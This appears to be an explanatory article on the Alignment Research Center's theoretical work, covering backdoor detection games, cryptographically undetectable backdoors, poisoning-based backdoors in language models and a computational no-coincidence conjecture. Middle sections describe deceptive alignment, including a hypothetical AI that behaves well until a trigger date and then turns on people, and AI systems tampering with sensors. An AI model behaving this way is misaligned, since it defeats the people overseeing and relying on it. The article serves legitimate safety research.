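Three simple arguments give estimates of the permanent of an n × n grid. They start from the product of the row averages, the product of the column averages, or the average of the whole grid raised to the power n. Each result is then multiplied by n!, the number of products in the sum. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), the permanent is 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. The row estimate is 13.5, the column estimate is 16 and the whole-grid estimate is 18.

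Regression can merge the row, column and whole-grid estimates of the permanent with an explicit formula when the entries are independent random draws from a bell curve. But the formula gives the whole-grid estimate a negative weight, so it can produce a negative result for a grid without negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. This happens when a grid with an odd number of rows, at least three, contains a single 1 and otherwise only zeros, because its row and column estimates are 0 and its whole-grid estimate is positive. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural way to correct this without losing accuracy. One could perhaps return the same fixed number for every grid without negative entries, but that would ignore all three arguments.

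For such grids there is a more natural merge:

$$\frac{\text{row estimate} \times \text{column estimate}}{\text{whole-grid estimate}}.$$

It starts from the whole-grid estimate and corrects it once for using one entry from each row and once for using one from each column. In the 2 × 2 example it gives 13.5 × 16 / 18 = 12, which is exactly right, and for the grid with a single 1 it correctly gives 0. It is never negative when all the entries are nonnegative. But it isn't right on average over grids of zeros and ones, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution for which it is.

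All of these formulas are quick to compute, so computational hardness doesn't explain the problem. Accuracy is defined in terms of adding corrections, and a sensible estimator that multiplies them fails the definition. The definition also depends on a distribution of problems, and the choice of distribution is largely arbitrary when the aim is to estimate one particular quantity. For these reasons Christiano and colleagues abandoned accuracy, although they still think a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. They had no satisfactory way to make that precise, and instead began building statistical models of the numbers that a network computes internally.

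## 2022 to 2024: explaining a finished model

An estimate of how often a network does something doesn't show why it did so for a particular input. Suppose a network can reach the same output by two routes. In late 2022, ARC asked whether an efficient program can always tell which route the network took for a given input. It hoped so but had no proof. By 2024 its researchers had turned to a related problem they could define exactly, and they found that cryptography rules out a general solution if whoever built the network wanted to hide something.

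### Two ways to pass a primality test

ARC's main example is a test for prime numbers. Pierre de Fermat discovered in the seventeenth century that if n is prime, a<sup>n</sup> and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. The Fermat test picks a random a below n and passes n if the two remainders are equal. A computer can run the test quickly even if n has hundreds of digits.

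Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2<sup>91</sup> leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 91, so 91 isn't prime. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Because of this, a<sup>561</sup> and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore by 561.

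There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. Someone who tried the test on random numbers would reasonably conclude that numbers pass because they are prime. But a search can return mostly exceptions, even when they are rare. For example, a search might look for numbers above 3 that pass for every a and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Such numbers are divisible by 3 and so can't be prime, which means the search will find only Carmichael numbers.

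ARC was worried about a similar mistake in AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. Cameras may show people safe and well because they are, or because somebody has tampered with the cameras. A system that searches for actions predicted to produce good footage could choose tampering. If no efficient program can tell the two cases apart, neither understanding the predictor better nor training it to report tampering will solve the problem.

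### What counts as a different mechanism

ARC has no formal definition of a mechanism, but it bases the idea on heuristic arguments. Suppose the best argument for why a network often outputs 1 is that a tenth of all inputs have some property φ and the network outputs 1 whenever the input has φ. If no equally simple argument avoids φ, then φ is part of the mechanism. For the Fermat test, φ is the property of being prime, because ARC knows of no way to argue that about one in ln n numbers near n passes without first working out how common primes are.

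In a 2023 interview with Mark Xu, then at ARC, Filan raised the case of an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then turns on people. Xu supposed that training ends on day 40 and explained why day 50 should then count as an anomaly. Any good argument for why the system behaved well in training must assume that the date check always gave the same result. That assumption fails on day 50, so the system's behaviour has a new mechanism, even if nobody can see anything wrong with its output. Xu acknowledged that harmless changes can look the same, since a system trained before 2024 has never seen a date in 2024 either.

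ARC conjectured that an efficient program can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms. It knew of no counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly different routes to the same output and no known efficient way to tell which one applies to a given input. Primality comes close, but better tests exist. The Miller–Rabin test also examines smaller powers of a. For n = 561 and a = 2, both 2<sup>560</sup> and 2<sup>280</sup> leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n, but 2<sup>140</sup> leaves 67. This means that 67 × 67 leaves 1. If n were prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 could give 1 when squared, so 561 isn't prime.

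Even so, ARC guessed only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so failing to think of a counterexample is weak evidence for it. A circuit can also respond to hidden structure without revealing it, since the Fermat test depends on a number's factors but doesn't find any of them.

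A program that distinguishes two mechanisms might also exist but be much harder to find than the network itself. For example, more than three centuries passed between Fermat's theorem and the first fast tests that catch Carmichael numbers. ARC wanted a general method that could turn the Fermat test, an explanation of why primes pass it, and some advice into a correct primality test. The advice would have to be shorter than the Fermat test and the explanation together. ARC had no such method, and one that works on any network without advice is probably too much to hope for, because the network could be obfuscated.

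The example may involve only one mechanism. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes the test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. This holds for Carmichael numbers by coincidence and for primes trivially, because the only prime factor of a prime n is n. ARC considered whether a good definition would treat the two as the same mechanism. Without a definition, nobody could prove or refute the conjecture.

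### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) replaced the vague question about mechanisms with a precise one about backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and almost normally on all other inputs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed something similar for a large class of deep networks. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave the defender the easier task of deciding, given a model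 and one input, whether that input is the trigger. In practice this would be enough to stop the model before it acted on the trigger.

The game uses a fixed class of functions, such as all circuits up to a certain size. Each function takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution D over inputs.
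2. A random draw from D determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from f on $x^*$, but the probability that it differs on a random input from D can be at most ε.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$. The defender has to say which.

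The defender sees the complete code of the function and can draw more inputs from D. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

### Why the trigger is random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on an ordinary-looking input and call either one the original. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which one had been modified. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this, and the timing of the draw also matters.

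For example, take the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with every input equally likely. Suppose the attacker sees $x^*$ before choosing f. The attacker can choose the f that outputs 1 only on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The two functions disagree on just two inputs. Whichever pair the defender receives looks like a function that outputs 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated input, so even a defender with unlimited time can only guess. The attacker wins by choosing an f that already has a backdoor, removing it, and presenting the result as the backdoored function.

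In the actual game, the attacker chooses $f$ before the random trigger $x^*$ is drawn, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on $x^*$. The only valid $f^*$ is then the function that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and nowhere else. The defender can win almost every time by rejecting any input on which the given function outputs 1.

### Defence without a time limit

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that, on some set of d inputs, functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The class in the previous example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

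Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor. More precisely, the best confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these fall below a half. If d is a million and $f^*$ differs from f on one input in a billion, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time and at most 99.95%. If $f^*$ may differ on one input in a million, an attacker can hold every defender to roughly a coin flip.

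To do this, the attacker uses a set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of outputs. The attacker picks a random pattern for $f$, then flips its value on the trigger to get $f^*$. A random pattern with one value flipped is still random, so nothing about $f^*$ shows that a value was flipped.

The defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the given input, because a different output from the given function would reveal the backdoor. To make this prediction, the defender runs the given function on random inputs from D and learns from the results. A 1994 theorem by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth guarantees that, with m − 1 examples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. This guarantee applies to the trigger because the trigger is also a random draw from D.

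However, the examples may come from $f^*$, which could differ from f on one of them. To keep the chance of this below 20%, the defender uses only about 1/(5ε) examples, or 200 million if ε is one in a billion. The defender then repeats the prediction many times with new examples and takes a majority vote, an idea that Steve Hanneke and colleagues had used against poisoned training data. The vote makes it very unlikely that contaminated examples decide the outcome.

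This works because, when ε is far below 1/d, a backdoored function has to make an exception that a function learned from ordinary examples would probably not make. The defender can do almost as well by choosing a random function from the class that is close to the given one and checking whether the two agree on the suspicious input.

### Efficient defence

The prediction method from 1994 takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked when an efficient defender can win. They call a class efficiently defendable if an efficient method can reach any desired confidence below 100% whenever ε is below some fixed inverse power of n and of 1/δ. Without such a bound on ε, even a defender with unlimited time would fail.

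Any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class drawn from any distribution, will probably produce a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs. The defender can use this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and take a vote as before. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 votes.

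The reverse isn't true in general. One counterexample is a class of 2<sup>n</sup> functions whose outputs all come from independent coin flips. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, but any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid $f^*$ and the defender wins by accepting everything.

This example becomes less trivial if each function has one exception, visible in its code. The attacker now has valid choices, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the exception. The functions still need either a table of random bits too large to store or access to a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that pseudorandom functions could replace the table, but they couldn't prove it, partly because two different keys might give nearly identical functions.

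### Reading the answer from a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the corresponding branch until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect the trigger by running the tree once on the suspicious input and rejecting the input if the tree checks too many different bits.

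Suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. A leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits covers a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of all inputs. The defender rejects if the input reaches a leaf that covers at most one input in 100,000, which means k is at least 17. An unmodified tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on at most 1% of inputs.

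On the trigger, f and $f^*$ reach leaves with different outputs, so they disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If f checks j bits on the trigger and $f^*$ checks k, at least a fraction 2<sup>−(j+k)</sup> of inputs reach both. This fraction can't be more than ε. If ε is below one in ten billion, at least one of the two leaves covers fewer than one input in 100,000. The leaf in f is unlikely to be that small, because the attacker chose f before the random draw of the trigger. So the small leaf is nearly always in $f^*$, and the defender catches it.

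This takes about as long as running the tree normally and doesn't use any other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence, and it uses the kind of information ARC wants heuristic explanations to provide. Learning a tree takes many examples, and at the time they didn't know whether any efficient algorithm could learn such trees from random examples alone.

It's harder to do the same for logical formulas. A defender could run a formula on the suspicious input and check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of its n input bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first n − 1 bits are 1 and the last is 0. If the new formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it outputs 1 on only one input in 2<sup>n−1</sup>, which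 would be easy to notice. Read's equivalent version nests the same conditions so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender would have to rewrite the formula to make the backdoor stand out.

No one yet knows whether formulas are efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues have no example of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they consider finding one a central challenge.

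### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of circuits whose size is at most a fixed power of n is not efficiently defendable, even if the attacker may change the output on only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a program whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't have its secret key K. Cryptographers can "puncture" the key at an input. The punctured key still gives the right output everywhere else, but it gives no efficient way to predict the output at that input better than by guessing. The attacker uses this to construct $f^*$, and the proof compares three programs:

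- f is an obfuscated version of the pseudorandom function with key K.
- $\tilde f$ is an obfuscated program that uses the key punctured at $x^*$, and has the correct output for $x^*$ stored separately.
- $f^*$ is the same as $\tilde f$ before obfuscation, except that it stores the opposite output for $x^*$.

The first two programs behave identically on every input, so iO ensures that no efficient test can tell them apart. The last two differ only in one stored bit. To distinguish them, a defender would have to know whether that bit is the pseudorandom function's real output, which looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. So no efficient test can tell f from $f^*$, even given $x^*$. Since $x^*$ was a random input, the defender's two possible situations look the same, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

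This goes further than the hidden trigger built from iO and a pseudorandom generator, where anyone given the secret seed could run the program on it and recognize the trigger from the output 1. Here, even when the defender runs the program on the trigger, the output looks no more suspicious than any other.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of these circuits is at most a fixed power of n while ε is 2<sup>−n</sup>. The program therefore contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but no efficient defender can extract it. A defender who had K could calculate the correct output for $x^*$ and compare it with the program's output.

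The construction also helps clarify ARC's conjecture about mechanisms. On the trigger $x^*$, $f^*$ returns a stored bit, while on all other inputs it calculates its output with the punctured key. There is an efficient program that distinguishes these cases by checking whether the input equals $x^*$, but nobody can efficiently construct it from $f^*$ alone. So the theorem shows that no efficient method can always find an efficient distinguisher from the finished program, but it doesn't refute the claim that one always exists.

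The theorem relies on iO, so it is as uncertain as the assumptions behind iO. However, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that the theorem might need only a pseudorandom function whose punctured key hides the location of the puncture. Cryptographers have built such functions from LWE, so if the suggestion is right, the result could hold even if the elliptic curves that the best-known construction of iO depends on were broken.

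### What the theorems assume about the builder

In all of these results, an attacker chooses the backdoored function to defeat the defender. ARC studied this situation because of its concern about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. A deceptively aligned model would resemble a backdoored one because it would act like a trustworthy model except on rare inputs that reveal it is no longer in training. The analogy puts ordinary training in the attacker's place, since no attacker would have inserted the behaviour.

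ARC doubts that the learning-based defence would work against deceptive models in practice, although the result for unlimited time suggests that it could. A deceptive model that differed from a trustworthy one on much more than one input in d would probably misbehave repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behaviour. So ε should be small enough for defence to be possible. But the defence depends on the trigger being random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Learning a new model from examples of the old one could also reproduce the deception.

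The theorem about circuits may be too pessimistic for the opposite reason. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. It finds it much more plausible that training hides things in a looser sense, and notes that researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside trained networks. But an efficient algorithm might still be able to interpret networks that people find unreadable.

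How the hidden behaviour gets into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence the model's function only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model the rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover an approximation of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to implant a rule that is too hard to learn.

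Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when recovering the key meant solving a problem closely related to LWE.

This removes one way for cryptographic hardness to enter a model, but the defender needs labelled examples that include triggers, and Kaneko doesn't show a general way to get them. Deceptive alignment also differs because the training data wouldn't contain labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which would arise from whatever the network had learned on other inputs.

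ARC proposed several changes to the game that might bring it closer to ordinary training. One would require the original function to be learned from a dataset, and another would limit the attacker's computing time. A third would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it had some property that takes a lot of computation to check. A fourth would show the defender a record of the attacker's computation, much as developers can watch a network train, and in the circuit example that record would contain K.

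The 2024 theorems leave open how hard it is to explain a typical network. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, accept that a model can be cryptographically obfuscated in the worst case, and study networks with random weights instead. Nobody designs such a network to hide anything, so if one did something extraordinary for no discoverable reason, deliberate obfuscation couldn't be the cause.

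## 2025: a formal conjecture that surprising behaviour has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, and part of its confidence in its research plan rests on this idea. The belief was too vague to prove or refute, but in 2023 ARC formulated a precise version for one kind of logic circuit. Eric Neyman published this version in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is only about whether explanations exist, so it could be true even if many of them are as hard to find as a cryptographic key.

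### Gowers' principle and Chebyshev's bias

Neyman started from Timothy Gowers' question of why mathematicians sometimes feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. Gowers' answer was the no-coincidence principle, the principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

The main example is π. Mathematicians widely believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run, but they had no proof when Neyman wrote. If the digits behave like random draws, the first million should contain about 100,000 threes, give or take 300. If threes made up 11% of all the digits instead of 10%, then by Gowers' principle there would be a reason. Nobody sees any sign of such a reason, and it would also have to have no visible effect on the first million digits. So the digits probably do appear equally often.

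The reason can be a proof or a heuristic argument that makes the fact unsurprising. The principle differs from ordinary induction. Someone who found that 11% of the first million digits were threes might expect the pattern to continue. Gowers' principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, and that reason might not apply to later digits.

ARC gives Chebyshev's bias as an example of an apparent coincidence that has an explanation. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are at least as numerous as those that leave 1, up to every limit below 26,861. The heuristic explanation, which involves the squares of primes, is well known, but in 2025 ARC could point only to proofs that assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

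Much of this is now provable. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determines how evenly the primes are spread out, and its generalized form (GRH) covers similar functions that track primes by their remainders. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of both, found with the AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

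Chebyshev's 1853 conjecture is therefore a theorem. He gave each odd prime p a weight of e<sup>−cp</sup>, counted as positive if p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and as negative if it leaves remainder 1. He conjectured that the total grows without limit as c approaches 0. According to *On variants of Chebyshev's conjecture* (2024), this is equivalent to GRH for the function that tracks these two remainders.

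Another version weights each prime p by 1/√p. Assuming only GRH, *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) proved that the share of limits up to x at which the primes leaving remainder 3 have the larger total approaches 100% as x grows. The typical gap grows like half of ln ln x, which is only about 2.7 when x is 10<sup>100</sup>.

The best-known figure is that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 lead the unweighted count 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. This result is still conditional. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak derived it in 1994 from the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the further assumption that no linear equation with whole-number coefficients links the heights of the zeros. *The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026) still needed that further assumption.

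This history fits ARC's view that explanations can be much shorter than proofs. The heuristic reason takes a few sentences, while Rubinstein puts the original formal proof of GRH at about 17 million lines and a condensed one at about 76,000. But this is only one example, and ARC chose it because someone had already found the reason.

### The conjecture

Neyman narrowed the setting from mathematics in general to reversible circuits, whose gates never destroy information. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

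The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has the property P, there is a π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit here has n<sup>2</sup> layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly chosen wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC doubts that these details matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs thoroughly. It also thinks advice only slightly longer than the circuit would probably be enough.

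### How unlikely the property is

There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits, each of these inputs has a probability of about 2<sup>−n</sup> of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If we treat them as independent, the probability that none of them does is

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^{n}}.$$

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of them should break the property. The probability that none does is roughly 10<sup>−445</sup>.

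Even this probability isn't small enough by the counting rule for outrageous coincidences. A random circuit with n = 10 has 1,000 gates, and there are about 10<sup>7,850</sup> ways to choose and connect them. At a probability of 10<sup>−445</sup> each, a huge number of these circuits should have the property by luck. But as n grows, the default probability e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup> shrinks far faster than the number of possible circuits grows. For n = 20, there are about 10<sup>70,000</sup> ways to build a circuit, and the default probability is about 10<sup>−455,000</sup>. From n = 17 on, we should expect no circuit to have the property by luck. The conjecture is about how the length of the advice and the running time of V grow, so small values of n don't matter to it.

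Circuits with the property do exist at every size. A simple example flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has some structure responsible for it, and that short advice can identify this structure for V.

The conjecture requires structure that an efficient program can check, and rarity alone doesn't guarantee that. If one circuit in 2<sup>k</sup> had the property, we could list all the circuits that have it and identify each by its place in the list, which takes k fewer bits than writing out the circuit. But V would have to work through the list to use such a description, and that would take far too long.

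The default probability is based on the assumption that random circuits resemble random rearrangements. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient observer can tell the two apart once the circuits' depth is a little more than proportional to n. A weaker result is enough to show that the property is rare. Dunbar and Aaronson cite a 2025 proof by William Gay and colleagues that the outputs of random reversible circuits of polynomial size are very nearly independent. If any two outputs are close enough to independent, the number of inputs that break the property averages 2<sup>n</sup> with a standard deviation of about 2<sup>n/2</sup>. The probability that this number is zero is then at most about 2<sup>−n</sup>. This bound is far larger than e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup> but still tiny for large n.

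### Versions that ARC abandoned

ARC first looked for a formal principle about graphs. A random graph can be made from three groups of n points by joining each pair of points from different groups with a probability of about 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, it has about n<sup>1.5</sup> triangles, with a standard deviation of about n<sup>0.75</sup>. For n = 10,000, the average is about a million triangles and the standard deviation is about 2,000. ARC called a triangle count an outrageous coincidence if it was at least of order n<sup>1.75+ε</sup>, for some fixed ε above 0. This is about n<sup>1+ε</sup> standard deviations above the average, so for large n we should expect no graph at all to reach it by chance.

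In this setting the principle is true. The connections between each pair of groups form a table of zeros and ones, and we subtract the average density from every entry. If the graph has that many triangles, either it has far too many edges or one of the tables contains an unusually strong overall pattern (a large singular value). The advice can be two lists of n numbers that describe this pattern, and V can check it in a single pass over the edges. Random graphs almost never contain a pattern that strong.

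ARC required V to run in linear time here, because V could count the triangles in polynomial time. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer loops and to permanents, even though permanents are #P-hard to calculate. ARC concluded that these problems were too simple to be an interesting test and turned to circuits, which can contain any kind of computation.

ARC's first version for circuits used n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was a circuit always outputting 1. But ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. Gates such as AND lose information, so after enough layers, most circuits give the same output on every input, and always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Even with a better choice of random circuits, V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few hundred inputs and accept if every output was 1. This would accept every circuit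 with the property and hardly any others, but it wouldn't explain why a circuit always outputs 1.

The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. The default probability is again about e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>. V can no longer succeed by sampling, because a circuit that behaved like a random function would output all zeros on only about one input in 2<sup>n</sup>, too few for a feasible sample to find. But most ordinary random circuits still give a constant output. Reversible circuits avoid this problem because they never send two different inputs to the same output.

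The choice of gates can still make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1, so it leaves three zeros unchanged. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore sends the all-zero input to itself and can't have property P. The conjecture would be true for such circuits simply because none of them has P. Neyman's random circuits also use gates that change three zeros.

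### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether a reversible circuit has the property P is coNP-hard. Neyman shows this by turning any ordinary circuit C, with n input bits and one output bit, into a reversible function C′. It takes three strings x, y and z of n bits each:

$$C'(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}(x,y,z) & \text{if } C(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } C(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is z with every bit flipped. C′ is reversible because x is still there in the output, so anyone can work out whether z was flipped and flip it back.

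The property P only concerns inputs where z is all zeros. For these inputs, the output ends in n ones if C(x) = 0, which is allowed, and in n zeros if C(x) = 1, which violates P. So C′ has the property exactly when C is unsatisfiable, meaning it never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable".) For example, if C outputs 1 when its two input bits are both 1, then C′ leaves the input 11 00 00 unchanged, and the property fails. Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so deciding P is at least as hard.

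Building C′ from reversible gates takes care because every wire already carries part of the input, so there are no spare wires with known values. Jordan (2013, *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*) overcame the same difficulty for a related problem by turning a logical formula into a long series of rearrangements of five bits. Whatever the bits' starting values, the rearrangements combine into a fixed cycle if the formula is true and cancel out if it is false. Similar techniques can use the wires of y as scratch space for C′ and restore them at the end.

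If V never made a mistake, no advice would work for any circuit without the property. The advice for a circuit with the property would then be a short, quickly checked certificate that the property holds. Since deciding P is coNP-hard, every true coNP claim would have such a certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a V that makes no mistakes exists. ARC's researchers share the standard view that NP and coNP differ.

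Jordan gives an example of what follows if they do. Simple local replacement rules can turn any circuit of Toffoli gates into any other that computes the same function, but for some pairs the number of replacements needed grows faster than any fixed power of the circuits' size. So even when a circuit returns every input unchanged, there may be no short list of replacements that shows it.

Because V may make mistakes on 1% of random circuits, it only has to detect structure that random circuits lack and that could give a circuit the property, which is much easier than confirming that the circuit has it. For example, V can accept C′ because C′ leaves x and y unchanged, without determining whether C is satisfiable. V will then wrongly accept C′ for every satisfiable C, but these circuits are an insignificant share of random ones.

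ARC gives a similar example. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. When the input ends in n zeros, the 2n bits to be scrambled can take only 2<sup>n</sup> values, and each has a probability of about 2<sup>−n</sup> of breaking the property. The property therefore holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, even though luck may be all that distinguishes it from those that don't. The unchanged bits therefore have to be enough for V to accept.

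This makes the advice much weaker than a proof. It shows that the property is no longer an outrageous coincidence, but not that the circuit has it. ARC also acknowledges that some V might satisfy the conjecture without using anything we would recognise as structure.

### Reducing the error

The 99% figure is arbitrary. ARC suspects that V could be right about all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits, or about any fixed fraction below 100% if the advice can be longer. A later argument derives the fixed-fraction version from the original conjecture and one extra assumption.

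A circuit is a false positive if it lacks the property P but some advice makes V accept it. That advice and an input that breaks the property together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false positive, so recognising false positives is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation f from circuits to circuits such that C is a false positive exactly when f(C) lacks the property.

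The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. If C has the property, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) has the property too and V accepts both. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks the property, so V may reject f(C). Repeating this with further translations can remove more false positives.

The weak point is that f(C) is not a random circuit. A translation might always produce circuits with the structure that makes V wrongly accept, and then the error rate would not fall. The argument therefore assumes that some translation always avoids this in at least a fixed fraction δ of cases. After m rounds, the share of circuits that V wrongly accepts is at most (1 − δ)<sup>m</sup> of the original 1%. If δ is a half, 14 rounds reduce this share to less than one in a million.

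If each translation can square the size of a circuit, each round doubles the exponent in V's running time, so 14 rounds multiply the exponent by 16,384. V still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but it would be too slow to use in practice. One ARC researcher found the stronger conjecture plausible but didn't see why the assumption about translations should be true.

V's running time probably has to grow quickly as its error rate shrinks. There are about 10<sup>70,000</sup> ways to build a circuit with n = 20, so a V with an error rate below 10<sup>−70,000</sup> would be right about all of them. If the running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits in the error rate, V could reach zero error in polynomial time, and NP would equal coNP.

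### From circuits to neural networks

The surprising property ARC most wants to explain is that a trained network does far better on its training data than a random network would. ARC expects the explanation to describe the statistics of the network's internal activity, including facts the network has learned, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

One proposal is to state the conjecture directly for transformers. V would have to accept every network that predicts some kind of random text well on average, and reject 99% of random networks. But sampling may be enough to satisfy this version, because the advice could be a text that the network predicts well. An untrained network that gives every token nearly the same probability predicts no text well, so V could reject it without examining its structure. As with the circuits that always output 1, the conjecture would then be true whether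 or not the network's behaviour has an explanation.

In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version that is closer to the one for reversible circuits. They first asked when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function. In their model, the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs changes from layer to layer in a way that depends only on the activation function, the simple rule that each unit applies to its total input. They proved that the correlation shrinks towards zero exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve:

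$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average output of about 0.4, so it fails this condition. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep ReLU network, all inputs end up with nearly the same output. Subtracting the average from ReLU's output fixes this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh already meets the condition.

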